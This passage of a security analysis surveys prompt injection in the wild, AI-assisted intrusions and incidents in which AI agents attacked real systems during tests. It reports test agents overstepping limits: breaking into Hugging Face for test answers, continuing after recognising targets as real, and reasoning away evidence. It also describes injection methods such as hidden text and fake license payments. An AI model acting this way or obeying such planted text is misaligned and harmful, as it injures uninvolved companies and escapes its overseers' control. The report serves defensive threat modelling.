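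To use the attack Manifold demonstrated, an attacker would first have to persuade somebody to install a malicious extension, which criminals have done for years. The program's failure to check where a command came from is also a familiar flaw. The attack didn't rely on text that fooled the model, so it is more like the poisoned packages than EchoLeak, even though EchoLeak also involved an assistant that reads private mail.

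### Which parts were specific to AI?

Some of these attacks would also have worked on a company that uses no AI. The attackers who compromised LiteLLM would only have needed a different popular package, and PyPI reports that malware from the same chain of thefts also reached telnyx, another Python package. The counterfeit Postmark tool would have worked as a plain email library. Guo and colleagues found a malicious skill whose code was functionally identical to an older malicious Python package's, except for the address it contacted.

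Even the suspected entry into Cline resembles an older kind of attack. PyPI's guidance to developers warns that attackers have used the titles of proposed code changes to inject commands into automated workflows, with no model involved. The usual fix is to make the workflow treat the title strictly as data. That fix was not available for Cline because its agent had to read the title and decide what to do about it. The defense would have had to limit what the agent could do next.

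Agents changed the consequences in some of these cases, because a coding agent can install a poisoned package unsupervised and a server full of model keys is worth more to a thief. The attacker doesn't need a new technique in either case. The table's fourth column lists only what depended on an AI system.

| Entry point | Case | Evidence level | Specific to AI | Would work on ordinary software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
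| Poisoned package | LiteLLM, March 2026 | Successful | Only the choice of target | Stolen token, credential stealer |
| Counterfeit plug-in | postmark-mcp, September 2025 | Successful | The range of mail an assistant sends | Backdoor that copies email |
| Malicious add-ons | OpenClaw skills, early 2026 | Attempted; victims likely but uncounted | An agent may follow the instructions itself | Fake prerequisite, password stealer |
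| Stolen token | Cline release, February 2026 | Successful | Nothing in the publication itself | All of it |
| Text in a bug report | Cline's issue-sorting agent, early 2026 | Demonstrated; real use probable | The agent obeys the title | Tampering with shared build storage |
| Text in a code repository | ambient-code, February 2026 | Attempted, blocked | The planted instructions | The campaign's other methods |
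| Text in altered software | Trivy's editor extension, early 2026; Amazon's assistant, July 2025 | Attempted | The victim's agent does the attacker's work | Getting altered code into a release |
| Exposed server | Langflow, 2025; Flowise, 2026 | At least attempted | The model keys stored there | Running code on an unpatched server |
| Conversation with the agent | Meta's support assistant, spring 2026 | Successful | Persuading a model | Persuading a human support worker |
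| Incoming email | EchoLeak, 2025 | Demonstrated | The assistant obeys text in an email | Very little |
| Another browser extension | Claude for Chrome, July 2026 | Demonstrated | The assistant can read mail and documents on command | Faking a user's click |

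## How common is prompt injection outside the laboratory?

Planted instructions are rare on the public web, and most come from website owners who want to annoy AI crawlers or keep them away. A count covering 1.2 billion web addresses found such instructions on about eight pages in a million, and attempts to steal data on fewer than one in 100 million. These figures cover only pages that anyone can visit. The attacks described in the previous section used bug reports, code repositories and a support chat, which a scan of the web would mostly miss.

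### Google's search

In April 2026, Google published the results of a search for prompt injection in Common Crawl, a public archive that releases monthly snapshots of 2 to 3 billion web pages. Google's threat intelligence staff wanted to know whether real attackers use the technique and what they hope to achieve.

When Google searched web pages for common injection phrases, most of the early matches were harmless articles about prompt injection that quoted the phrases attackers use. Google therefore used its Gemini model to assess the intent of each passage and whether it fit the page's subject. People then reviewed what was left.

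| Category | What the author wanted |
|---|---|
| Harmless prank | To make AI assistants behave oddly, for instance by changing their tone |
| Helpful guidance | To have AI summaries include context that readers need |
| Search engine optimization | To have AI assistants recommend the author's business over others |
| Deterring AI agents | To keep agents off the site or waste their resources |
| Malicious: data theft | To obtain private data through the agent |
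| Malicious: destruction | To have the agent delete files on its user's computer |

The categories share some methods. To deter agents, one site owner tried to lure them to a second page that never finishes loading. Some of the promotional injections Google found were more elaborate, including one apparently written by an automated marketing tool.

Google found few attempts at data theft, and those were crude. The example it gives is a website author's experiment. In 2025, researchers published working methods for stealing data through prompt injection, but Google did not see a significant number of pages using them. It also thought the destructive commands were unlikely to succeed, and it attributed most of what it found to individuals running experiments or playing pranks.

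Google repeated the search on several snapshots and found that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google takes this as a sign of growing interest among attackers. However, it doesn't report the counts, so the increase could be from 25 pages to 33, for example. Some of the growth may also be pranks, since Google counts a prankster's command to delete files as malicious.

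### A count of 1.2 billion addresses

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) provide the missing counts in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They processed about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot, or 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). They searched for 3,963 phrases in the pages and in the HTTP headers, the technical information that servers send with a page and browsers don't display.

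The search produced 27,860 matches in Common Crawl, and the researchers confirmed 12,075 of them, or 43%. Two reviewers sorted the matches into groups and rejected tutorials, source code examples and news articles. They accepted every match in a header, reasoning that such phrases have no ordinary use there.

They then found 3,312 more instances through Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines, bringing the total to 15,387 instances on 11,722 pages. The added instances help show what people plant but not how common prompt injection is, because the researchers searched only for machines that matched the phrases.

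Site operators had placed 80.6% of the Common Crawl instances on their own sites, more than half of them in headers. Another 17.6% were in material that a platform publishes for others, such as job advertisements. Only 1.8%, or 220 instances, were in comments and other user contributions. Threat models for agents often feature a stranger who plants text on someone else's reputable site, but this was the least common of the three cases. A site's operator can also be a criminal, so the text's stated aims are a better guide to intent than who placed it.

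| Aim | Instances | Share of all 15,387 |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 58% |
| Protect personal information or copyrighted content | 4,093 | 27% |
| Expose a visitor as a bot | 3,096 | 20% |
| Override the agent's task for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 17% |
| Promote a product, source or job candidate | 1,521 | 10% |
| Steal data | 13 | 0.1% |

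The shares total more than 100% because one instance can have several aims. Khodayari and colleagues class disruption as offensive, but the most common text in the collection only asks the model for random numbers. One of their examples combines that request with a warning against training AI on the site's content, so its author was probably trying to spoil the data for scrapers. The same sentence can count as an attack or a defense depending on who wrote it and why.

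The more dangerous aims are a small part of the total. In 157 instances, the text contained commands that can delete files or database tables. Of the 13 attempts at data theft, nine targeted the model's system prompt (the standing instructions from its developer) and four targeted secrets such as access keys.

People copy these texts from each other. The researchers grouped similar wordings into 363 templates, and 54 of those accounted for 95% of all instances. Many of the texts are also old. Of the pages that the Internet Archive had saved a year earlier, about two thirds already contained an injection at that time. However, this comparison only covers pages that had an injection in October 2025, so it would miss a scam page that appeared in spring and was gone by summer.

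### Why prevalence is not a rate of attack

Dividing the Common Crawl counts by the amount searched gives the prevalence:

| Unit | With an injection | Searched | Per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instances | 12,075 | 1.2 billion addresses | 10.1 |
| Pages | 9,676 | 1.2 billion addresses | 8.1 |
| Hosts | 285 | 24.8 million hosts | 11.5 |

One site owner's decision can add thousands of pages to such a count. The second most common template, for example, appeared on 1,463 pages but only two hosts. For text that operators put on their own sites, the number of hosts is therefore more informative than the number of pages.

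An agent's attack rate is the share of its tasks in which it encounters text planted by someone who means harm. The prevalence figure doesn't measure this, because most of the people it counts are not attackers and it weights every archived page equally, although agents don't visit pages at random. Khodayari and colleagues found lower rates of injection among the 10,000 most popular sites, so an agent that stays on well-known sites should encounter fewer injections than the average suggests. An agent that follows search results could encounter more, if an attacker has pushed a malicious page to the top. Companies that run agents could estimate the attack rate from their own logs of the pages their agents read.

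A later scan found that most text addressed to agents isn't prompt injection. In *Prompt injection in HTTP headers*, Andrews (2026) examined the headers of 217 million Common Crawl responses on behalf of Signals Corps, a company that sells security for agents. The scan found 7,959 sites with headers aimed at AI agents, and 30 injection attempts. The company also checked 113,457 sites for llms.txt, a file in which a site can address language models, and found two injection attempts.

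The earlier study found 5,408 header injections placed by site operators, but they came from at most 179 hosts, since a server that sends such a header tends to send it with many pages. Thirty is therefore not as low by comparison as it seems.

### How often models obey

Khodayari and colleagues also tested how models respond to these pages. They picked 100 different injections, each with the page it came from, and asked 13 models to summarize every page in four formats. That made 5,200 trials, and they checked each answer by hand. The models followed the planted text in 81 trials, or 1.6%.

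| Format of the page | Model followed the text | Model failed to give a usable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Snapshot of the page as displayed | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Full server response, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

The highest rate, 8%, came from the three smallest models reading plain text. The other groups of models had plain-text rates between 2.4% and 3.4%.

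The researchers attribute the difference between formats to what each one preserves. Many injections are hidden on the page, for example in white letters on a white background, and a model can see this in the page's code. Converting the page to plain text removes that clue, so the planted sentence looks like any other. Part of the difference arose because pages in HTML or as full server responses were often too long for a model to process, and a model that fails to answer can't follow an injection. The snapshots are better evidence for the researchers' explanation, because models seldom failed on them yet still followed injections less often than in plain text.

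The two closed-source models, GPT-5.4 and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Mini, pointed out the injection in 25.1% of their trials, compared with 4.8% for the small models. But in six trials a model identified the planted instruction and followed it anyway, in one case by switching to German.

These percentages don't measure how often an attacker would take over an agent. The models had no tools, so the worst possible result was a bad summary. In the terms Baek and colleagues proposed for judging such experiments, a successful injection changed only the model's response. Also, people had left these injections on the web, often as jokes, and most had probably never tested them on these models. A criminal who wanted a particular agent to make a payment could try many wordings first and publish the best one.

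### What both scans miss

Common Crawl skips sites that require a login or forbid crawling, which excludes most social media. Google has seen prompt injections on social media and is saving them for a separate study. The archive also contains no private email or company documents, and it covers code repositories poorly. A crawler may save some of a public repository's web pages, but an agent that downloads the repository reads every file in it. The crawler cannot access private repositories.

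These gaps matter more than their size suggests, because agents often have access to valuable data in places the crawler can't visit. An assistant that reads a mailbox can usually also search it and send messages. An attacker who wants a company's files therefore has good reason to email that assistant directly rather than put up a web page and wait for it to visit. A low count on the public web is weak evidence that prompt injection is also rare in email.

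Both scans also began by searching for known phrases, which makes crude injections easier to find than careful ones. An attacker who avoids the usual wording, writes in another language or puts the instructions in an image could escape both. Khodayari and colleagues add that a site could show an injection only to visitors that look like AI agents and serve Common Crawl a clean page. They call their figures a lower bound for explicit injections in text. Google's conclusion that attackers show little sophistication is limited in the same way, because its first filter would have removed some of the more sophisticated attackers.

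### Pages with a criminal purpose

Security companies that look for malicious pages have found more worrying examples. Unit 42, the research group at Palo Alto Networks, described a series of cases in March 2026. The most elaborate was a scam advertisement for "military glasses", with a fake discount and invented customer comments. Its page contained 24 separate injections, hidden or encoded in many ways, all meant to make an AI ad reviewer approve it. Unit 42 had first reported the page in December 2025, during the period that Google's comparison covers, so at least one attacker was already putting in more effort than Google's summary suggests. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which the injections worked against an ad-checking system in use.

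Four of its 12 other examples were attempts to make an agent spend money (on a subscription, a donation, a pair of running shoes, and a $5,000 payment to the author). Two contained destructive commands, and one asked for a company's contact data. Three promoted a betting site, a job candidate and a spa, and the other two made the agent produce nonsense or an endless answer.

Among the injected prompts Unit 42 detected, the most common aim was to produce irrelevant output (28.6%), followed by destroying data (14.2%). Unit 42 grades severity by the apparent aim of each prompt, because defenders rarely see which attempts succeed. It therefore rates as critical a hidden comment containing a command to delete an agent's database. Google found similar commands and considered them unlikely to work. The two companies disagree more about whether to grade a threat by its aim or its chance of success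 than about the evidence.

Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes ten more cases, which the security company Forcepoint found by searching for four common phrases. They include attempts to obtain an access key, delete files and collect donations. The site with the $5,000 payment is also in Unit 42's collection, so the two collections aren't independent.

Sewani treats the cases as more malicious than the evidence supports. One contains instructions for the assistant to refuse to discuss a page and offer a poem about corn. Another contains instructions to credit a blogger and mention cows repeatedly. A third is in a comment that its author labeled as AI humor, a label Sewani takes for camouflage. Even the request for an access key mentions a "flag", the usual name for the hidden prize in a hacking contest, so the page may be part of a puzzle. Sewani also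 writes that every case ends with a real-world action, but the evidence is text on web pages, with no record of an agent obeying it.

The report also cites a template shared by several sites as evidence of "organized tooling". The larger study weakens this inference. If 54 templates account for 95% of injections, and most of the people writing them are site owners trying to keep crawlers away, then two sites with the same wording have probably copied a popular phrase. Khodayari and colleagues found no evidence of coordination in their data.

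Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* covered reports that Google and Forcepoint published in the same week, and described a web slowly filling up with traps for agents. The 32% increase Google reported gives some support to the claim of slow growth, but such pages are still rare, at eight in a million, and many of them are jokes.

Two campaigns that the security company Zscaler reported in July are better evidence of criminal intent. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the attackers in both campaigns first manipulated search engines to rank their sites highly. One site imitated the documentation of a Python library. Its hidden text told any agent working on a programming task that it had to buy a $3 license key to fix an error, and explained how to pay in cryptocurrency. The other site impersonated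 DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and instructed agents to treat it as the genuine DeBank site.

Zscaler then sent its own agent to the sites, running it on 26 models. Four models made the payment. Two models accepted the false DeBank as legitimate, but only when the researchers hadn't given them the real site for comparison. These tests are better evidence about agents than the summarization trials, because this agent could spend money and the page suited its task. However, they still took place in an isolated test environment.

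The payment scam probably never worked on a stranger's agent. SC Media reports that the attacker's wallet had received some payments, but none for the amount the site requested. The campaign therefore counts as attempted. Zscaler's Amit Banker told the outlet that the low price may be deliberate, since a few dollars would fit within an agent's spending limit and might not trigger a fraud alert.

This page is the most relevant one in any of these collections for the company with the coding agent, because the attackers built their site to appear in the results when an agent searches for documentation.

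### Has sophistication increased?

These cases change Google's finding in one respect, but the injected text itself is still simple. In Unit 42's data, 85.2% of the methods for getting past a model's safeguards were what the group calls social engineering, such as a false claim of authority. Technical tricks like splitting a command into pieces were rare. The glasses advertisement, with its many layers of encoding, was an exception.

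The deception around the injected text has become more professional. The payment scam combined a high search ranking, a believable imitation and a price that an agent might be allowed to pay, all of which fraudsters already use on people. Zscaler notes that the same site also tried to cheat human developers. This resembles the simple phishing methods that Apruzzese and colleagues found. Low sophistication is less reassuring than it sounds, because an injection can be dangerous without being technically advanced.

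### Injection tools for sale

Criminals have also begun to sell tools for places that web scans can't reach. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported this in August, based on research by the email security company Proofpoint. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* describes advertisements on closed criminal forums for programs that put injections into emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages, with subscriptions starting at around $150 a month.

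The email tool adds instructions in white text on a white background, which the recipient doesn't notice but an assistant may read. The calendar tool disguises the instructions as a meeting agenda. In Proofpoint's example, the invitation entered the victim's calendar before the victim accepted it, so an assistant that summarizes the day's meetings could read the text without any action by its user. Sellers also plan to put injections in online advertisements, which could appear on otherwise harmless sites.

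Some of these products may not work. One tool places its instructions in a part of the PDF file that an agent might never process, and Proofpoint calls that method debatable. But because the file's only malicious content was a sentence, VirusTotal's antivirus programs did not flag it.

An advertisement shows that a seller expects customers, which is weaker evidence than an attack. Proofpoint describes the methods as experimental and has not seen criminals use hidden-text injection regularly or on a large scale. It suspects that criminals have little reason to change while deceiving people still works so well. Google makes a similar argument about costs and benefits, but expects the balance to shift as agents become more capable and automation makes attacks cheaper. Both companies sell security products, so they have a commercial interest in that forecast. Buyers of the advertised tools already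 don't need to know how to write an injection or hide it in a file.

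## What is known of intrusions carried out by AI agents?

Criminals and spies have used AI agents to break into dozens of organizations, and agents have also broken into real systems that nobody had chosen as targets. Most of the techniques were familiar. The agents mainly made intrusions faster and cheaper, and let one person attack more targets at once.

### Anthropic's banned accounts

The most detailed figures on how attackers use AI come from Anthropic, which sells the AI model Claude. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyzes 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for using Claude in malicious cyber activity. The study leaves out banned accounts that lacked enough detail to match their activity to ATT&CK. The researchers summarized each account, extracted the techniques mentioned in the summary, and looked them up in the ATT&CK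 catalog. This produced 13,873 observations covering 482 techniques and all 14 tactics that ATT&CK had at the time. The technique count includes sub-techniques and a few entries from the separate catalog for phones.

| What the account used Claude for | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Developing capabilities, mostly malware | 69% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a computer | 55.9% |
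| Weakening defenses | 54.9% |
| Lateral movement, which means spreading from one computer to others in the same network | 6.5% |

Most of these people used Claude to prepare. Lateral movement, privilege escalation, data theft and the final damage together made up only 8.7% of the observations. The study records only the steps for which attackers used Claude, so this figure doesn't show that they rarely did these things. Someone who wrote malware with Claude and then explored the victim's network by hand would appear only as a malware author.

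The figures for these 832 cases show what attackers wanted help with, which is useful for a threat model, but they are not a count of attacks or of intrusions by agents. Although about 80% of the users misused Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a criminal can use a coding agent to write a program without ever using the agent against a victim.

Requests shifted somewhat toward live operations during the year. In the second half, looking up accounts on a compromised system rose by 8.9% and automated data theft by 6.2%, while capability development fell by 12% and phishing by 8.6%. The median account used Claude for 16 techniques in each half.

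### A risk score that adds

Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the user's threat profile, the model's contribution to the requested harm, and the actual or potential impact. Anthropic adds these factors. Many security teams multiply such factors instead, which makes the whole risk zero if any one of them is zero. Suppose each factor ran from 0 to 10 and a curious beginner with no bad intentions got Claude to build a working computer worm. The case might score 0 for threat profile, 8 for the model's contribution and 6 for impact. Addition would give 14 out of 30, while multiplication would give 0.

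Anthropic chose addition because it wants to notice the worm before anybody releases it. A high score therefore doesn't predict a successful attack, and an account can score well above zero without a single victim. The same caution applies to the study's best-known result, that the share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues take this as evidence that attackers are moving toward riskier work, but they acknowledge that better detection may have contributed.

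Accounts that used Claude for lateral movement had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts, and the study treats lateral movement as the strongest marker of a high-risk user. However, lateral movement is also among the activities with the highest risk weight in the study's scoring. If that weight counts toward an account's total, the scoring itself produces part of the difference. The researchers tested for a similar problem with technical skill and found that removing it from the score barely changed the ranking, but that test doesn't cover the choice of techniques.

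### What one company can see

The study covers only users Anthropic caught and banned. An attacker who splits a job into harmless-looking requests may never enter the data, and one who leaves few details would be excluded when cases are selected. The study therefore can't establish its claim that the number of attackers using AI is growing. That would require a count of all detected accounts and a way to tell whether an increase came from more attackers or better detection.

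Attackers can also avoid AI providers. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) describes a group linked to China that Google suspects of breaking into cloud systems to run an open-weight model there. No AI provider could monitor the group's requests to that model. If the most careful attackers work this way, providers' records overrepresent careless ones.

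Google has a partly independent view, because its subsidiary Mandiant investigates break-ins for the victims. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in May, draws on those investigations and on misuse of Google's own Gemini models. It describes a move from early experiments to the use of AI on an industrial scale, consistent with the trend Anthropic reports. In September the group's chief analyst, John Hultquist, told The Hacker News that one can assume all threat actors now use AI in some capacity. This is an expert's assumption, and it covers uses as minor as having a chatbot correct the spelling in a phishing email.

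Verizon's annual breach report draws on cases from many organizations, but its 2026 edition includes some of Anthropic's results, based on 11 of the 12 months in the study by Guru and colleagues. Where the two reports agree about attackers' use of AI, they may be describing the same banned accounts, so Verizon's report is a weaker check on the study than it would normally be.

### GTG-1002

GTG-1002, the highest-risk actor in the study, scored the full 100 points. Anthropic uses that name for the group behind an espionage campaign it disclosed in November 2025. According to Guru and colleagues, the group compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. It connected Claude Code to open-source security-testing tools so the agent could run them itself instead of suggesting commands to a person. The agent then carried out much of the operation, from reconnaissance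 to data theft, and decided what to do next and which data to collect.

The group's techniques looked ordinary. It used 30 techniques under 13 tactics. Dozens of medium-risk accounts each used about as many, and several low-risk accounts used more. Across all 832 accounts, the number of techniques an account used correlated only weakly with its risk score (r = 0.27).

A list of ATT&CK techniques leaves out what made this group unusual. Someone who asks Claude 30 separate questions over a month can produce the same list as an agent that takes 30 connected steps in an afternoon. The list can show that an intruder logged in to a remote machine, but not who or what decided to do it, or how soon the next step followed.

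Outsiders doubted Anthropic's original account. The company had said that a Chinese state-sponsored group attacked roughly 30 targets and breached a small number of them, and estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work. Researchers quoted by Ars Technica that November questioned whether attackers could get such reliable work from a model that often frustrated other users, and compared the model to hacking tools that had been around for years. Others objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, such as network addresses or file signatures, which defenders could have used to check the account. Anthropic had also reported that Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes claimed to have credentials that didn't work.

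Later intrusions have largely resolved the first doubt, because agents did comparable work in cases that other organizations investigated. The objection about evidence is harder to answer. Anthropic shares technical indicators with government and industry partners, but the public still depends on the company's word for how much of this campaign the agent ran.

### Does ATT&CK need new terms?

Guru and colleagues conclude that ATT&CK lacks identifiers for the behavior that made GTG-1002 dangerous, including an agent orchestrating a whole attack and deciding in real time where to go next. They propose new categories that span the existing tactics, and Anthropic is discussing the idea with MITRE. All 13,873 observations fit in ATT&CK, but this is weak evidence that the catalog is complete, because the researchers were looking for techniques it lists.

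A defender who uses ATT&CK to decide what to look for in logs may not need the new terms, because a stolen key leaves much the same trace whether a person or an agent uses it. Elastic, which sells detection software, compared the stages of the July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion with its existing rules and concluded that the rules already covered that kind of behavior. Elastic has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the conclusion is plausible because the intruder stole credentials and moved between systems as human intruders do.

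The missing information matters more for deciding how quickly to respond. Hugging Face's intruder moved through several clusters over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week. A team that knew only the intruder's techniques might have decided that it could wait until Monday to respond. A threat model could therefore include speed and autonomy as assumptions about the attacker, even if MITRE never gives them identifiers.

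### Two criminal operations

Two reports of criminals using agents appeared two weeks apart in September 2026. They almost certainly describe separate operations, though news coverage makes them easy to confuse.

Google published the first on September 8. An attacker who apparently wanted money broke into an organization's cloud infrastructure and used it to harvest thousands of credentials belonging to others. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), the attacker built the harvesting system from an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and written instructions for agents. The agents scanned for targets, fixed their own technical problems and changed network addresses without an operator. ITPro reports that the planning, building and harvesting together took less than six hours. That time doesn't include the break-in at the first organization,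 because the attacker was already inside.

Gambit Security released the second report on September 22. According to PCWPlus' *600 ezer bankkártya adatait lophatták el AI-ügynökök segítségével*, Gambit gained access to one of the attacker's servers and reconstructed the campaign from its logs, the stolen data and checks of the affected websites. The attacker used three open-source agent systems. Strix looked for vulnerabilities, Cairn exploited them, and Hermes directed the operation and joined in the attacks.

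| | Google's case | Gambit's case |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point of the investigation | A compromised organization's cloud | The attacker's own server |
| Duration | Under six hours | From July into September |
| Agents | Built around a coding chatbot | Strix, Cairn and Hermes |
| What the attacker took | Thousands of credentials | More than 600,000 payment card records |
| Known victims | One organization, plus the owners of the credentials | At least 27 companies |

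The same person could be behind both, since neither investigation has publicly named anyone, but nothing in the published details connects them.

Gambit's case gives the best public figures on cost. Ofonagoro's *AI Agents Used to Steal 600K+ Credit-Card Records* (2026) reports that a single operator automated more than 100 attacks. The average cost was about $25 a target, and InternetUA's *Хакер за допомогою ШІ-агентів викрав дані понад 600 тисяч банківських карток* (2026) gives a range from $3.13 to $79.31. At the average price, 100 attacks would cost $2,500, or about $93 for each of the 27 companies breached. This excludes servers and the operator's time, but it suggests that an attacker can afford to fail on most targets.

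All of the more than 600,000 stolen card records came from only two of the victims. Ahmed (2026), in *Open-Source AI Agents Breach 27 Companies, Steal 600,000 Credit Card Records*, adds that the attacker put skimmers, which copy card details as customers pay, on compromised shopping sites. InternetUA counts 19 confirmed sites with skimmers, so more cards could have been stolen if nobody had intervened. Gambit warned the victims and worked with the internet company Cloudflare and the nonprofit Shadowserver Foundation to block the attacker's servers, but the attacker kept setting up new ones.

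Accounts differ on which AI models the operator used. *AI agents stole 600,000 credit card records for $25 a scan* (Constantin, 2026) names Claude, DeepSeek and GLM, while InternetUA lists Kimi instead of GLM. Both lists include Claude, so the "open-source" in some headlines applies to the agent software, not to every model it used. In both accounts, the models came from three companies, so each company could have seen only part of the campaign in its own records.

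### Attackers who leave their records behind

ThreatRoundup's *AI Agents Stole 737,793 Cards From Payment Processors for $3 a Target* (2026) describes a similar case from November. The security company SOCRadar found another operator's server open to the internet. Between November 17 and 25, the operator had used Strix to target 26 payment and affiliate companies. Three of them lost a total of 737,793 card numbers, of which 400,250 had not expired. SOCRadar has only medium confidence that Cairn's agents extracted the cards, and has not attributed the theft to a known group.

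The use of Strix and Cairn in both cases is weak evidence of a shared operator, because anyone can download both tools. It is better evidence that criminals can reuse ready-made agent software, as they have long reused other people's malware.

Investigators also learned about a suspected state-linked campaign from the attackers' own files. Paubox, citing The Register, describes an archive of 1,395 files documenting the campaign, which researchers called near-autonomous. In the first four days of July 2026, agents compromised 85 user accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. The operation later spread to suppliers and at least seven energy companies.

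Agent logs found on attackers' exposed servers are unusually good evidence because they show whether a person or an agent chose each command, which a victim's logs rarely do. But they overrepresent careless attackers, since investigators can read a server only if its owner left it exposed. A better-organized group might leave traces only in the victim's logs, and investigators might never learn that it used an agent.

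Speed can reveal an agent even without such files. CyberScoop reports that in an attack investigated by the security company Sysdig, an agent corrected a failed step and tried again 31 seconds later, and ran more than 600 distinct payloads. An ordinary script could more easily explain the speed than the retry, which required the agent to read an error and change its method.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

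The agents that broke into Hugging Face were OpenAI models taking a test of hacking skill. They were looking for the test's answers, and nobody had directed them to attack Hugging Face.

Hugging Face found that the intruder had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials used by its services. It found no evidence of tampering with the public models, datasets or applications on its platform, and it verified that its published software was clean. Many companies download models from Hugging Face, so altered models could have spread the damage much further.

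OpenAI later reported that its models also ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, gained full control of at least one, obtained some private data, and collected credentials for databases, code repositories, cloud services and the company's messaging platform. Agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, a less capable model than the one mainly responsible, copied some private test data into a public dataset, according to OpenAI. The agents also broke into one of OpenAI's own research clusters, though OpenAI says the episode did not affect its customers' data.

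Other services were involved to a lesser extent. In an update to its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) identified four accounts on four services that the models had entered with credentials exposed on the internet. The models used one account to relay traffic and another to store data, and only read from the other two. In September, Nolan (2026) reported that, according to researchers, the agents had reached at least 12 more websites. The agents may not have broken into these websites, since OpenAI had already disclosed that its models used various public web tools without compromising them.

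Hugging Face closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and advised its users to replace their access tokens. The commercial AI models it first tried to use to analyze the attack refused to process the attacker's commands, because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an intruder. The company switched to an open-weight model on its own machines and used it to go through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days.

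Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defense and for the details of the attack, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. On August 26, OpenAI published a technical report, and the evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research published their own. By then, OpenAI had quarantined the main model and paused part of the training of its newest models, and its largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold.

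The agents worked on separate test questions but exchanged messages and divided up the work. Some refused to take part. When one agent proposed emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, the reply on the agents' message board was a clear no. Another agent hesitated to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead when another posted "GO". A threat model that assumes one intruder with one plan would not account for this behavior, nor would a defense that relied on each agent's good judgment.

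### Claude's intrusions during tests

The three intrusions Anthropic found in its own test records were smaller and used simpler methods, such as guessing weak passwords. They came from six of the 141,006 test runs it reviewed, or about one in 23,500. That rate applies only to those tests, in which the prompt asked Claude to break into something and the usual safeguards were off.

| Model | What it accessed | When signs appeared that the target was real |
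|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | One company's credentials and a database with several hundred rows of production data | Recognized this in all four runs and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | A security company's credentials, through the malicious package described earlier, and then more of its systems | Considered the possibility but decided it was in a simulation |
| An unreleased research model | Another company's web application, after scanning about 9,000 targets | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |

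Anthropic suggests that its newer models may respond better, but cautions that three incidents in different tests are not a controlled comparison.

Anthropic stopped its cyber tests on the day it found the first suspicious records and notified the victims four days later. Neither of the two victims it had reached by July 30 had noticed anything, even though the intruder used basic methods and made no special effort to hide. This is troubling for anyone who relies on incident records, because these incidents would probably not be in any database if Anthropic hadn't searched its own logs.

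In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, meaning how well a model's behavior matches what its developers intend. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which the company published on August 31, also identifies two alignment problems. The models may have explained away evidence that the systems were real, which is a form of motivated reasoning, and they were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. Anthropic added monitoring that blocks such actions during tests and asked its outside testers to state clearly which systems a model may not touch.

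It also mentions a case in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the live internet during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access, so a model's mistaken belief that it was offline can't explain every such incident.

Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm that advises companies on these risks, wrote after the July disclosures that reports from two laboratories within nine days did not establish an industry pattern. The British case involved a third tester, but no new developer. Other developers may have had similar incidents without knowing it, since detection depends partly on whether they have looked.

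### Catalogs that assume a malicious person

According to Pustozerova and colleagues, conventional incident reporting assumes that a malicious actor exploits a flaw and that the operator of the flawed system is the victim. Hugging Face was such a victim, but none of the July disclosures involved a malicious actor, because the people running the tests meant no harm to the companies their models attacked.

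Neither of ATLAS's two labels, incident and exercise, fits the case. There was no malicious actor, and OpenAI's researchers had not set out to demonstrate anything on Hugging Face. Calling the case an exercise would obscure the fact that there was a real victim, but the incident label would attribute its techniques to criminals, who may not use them.

The assumption also affects which assets a defender protects. A company usually asks what a thief could sell or a spy would want. OpenAI's models went after the answers to a test, which few companies would consider as important as passwords and customer records. An agent may go after anything that seems to help with its task, even if it is worthless to a criminal.

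The assumption that attackers take the easiest route to their goal also works less well for AI agents. Many of OpenAI's agents already had the correct answer but kept attacking Hugging Face for days because they mistakenly believed that the test also checked how they had found it. The extra work did not improve their scores. Making an attack unprofitable, which may discourage a card thief, would not have discouraged these agents.

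Threat models can handle such agents by describing every actor's access, abilities and goals, and treating malice as optional. Anthropic's additive score already works this way, since an account with no harmful intent can still receive a high rating. ATLAS could similarly add a third label for agents that attack a target no person chose. Defenders could then learn from these cases without counting them as evidence of what criminals do.

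## Where do the catalogs and the incident record disagree?

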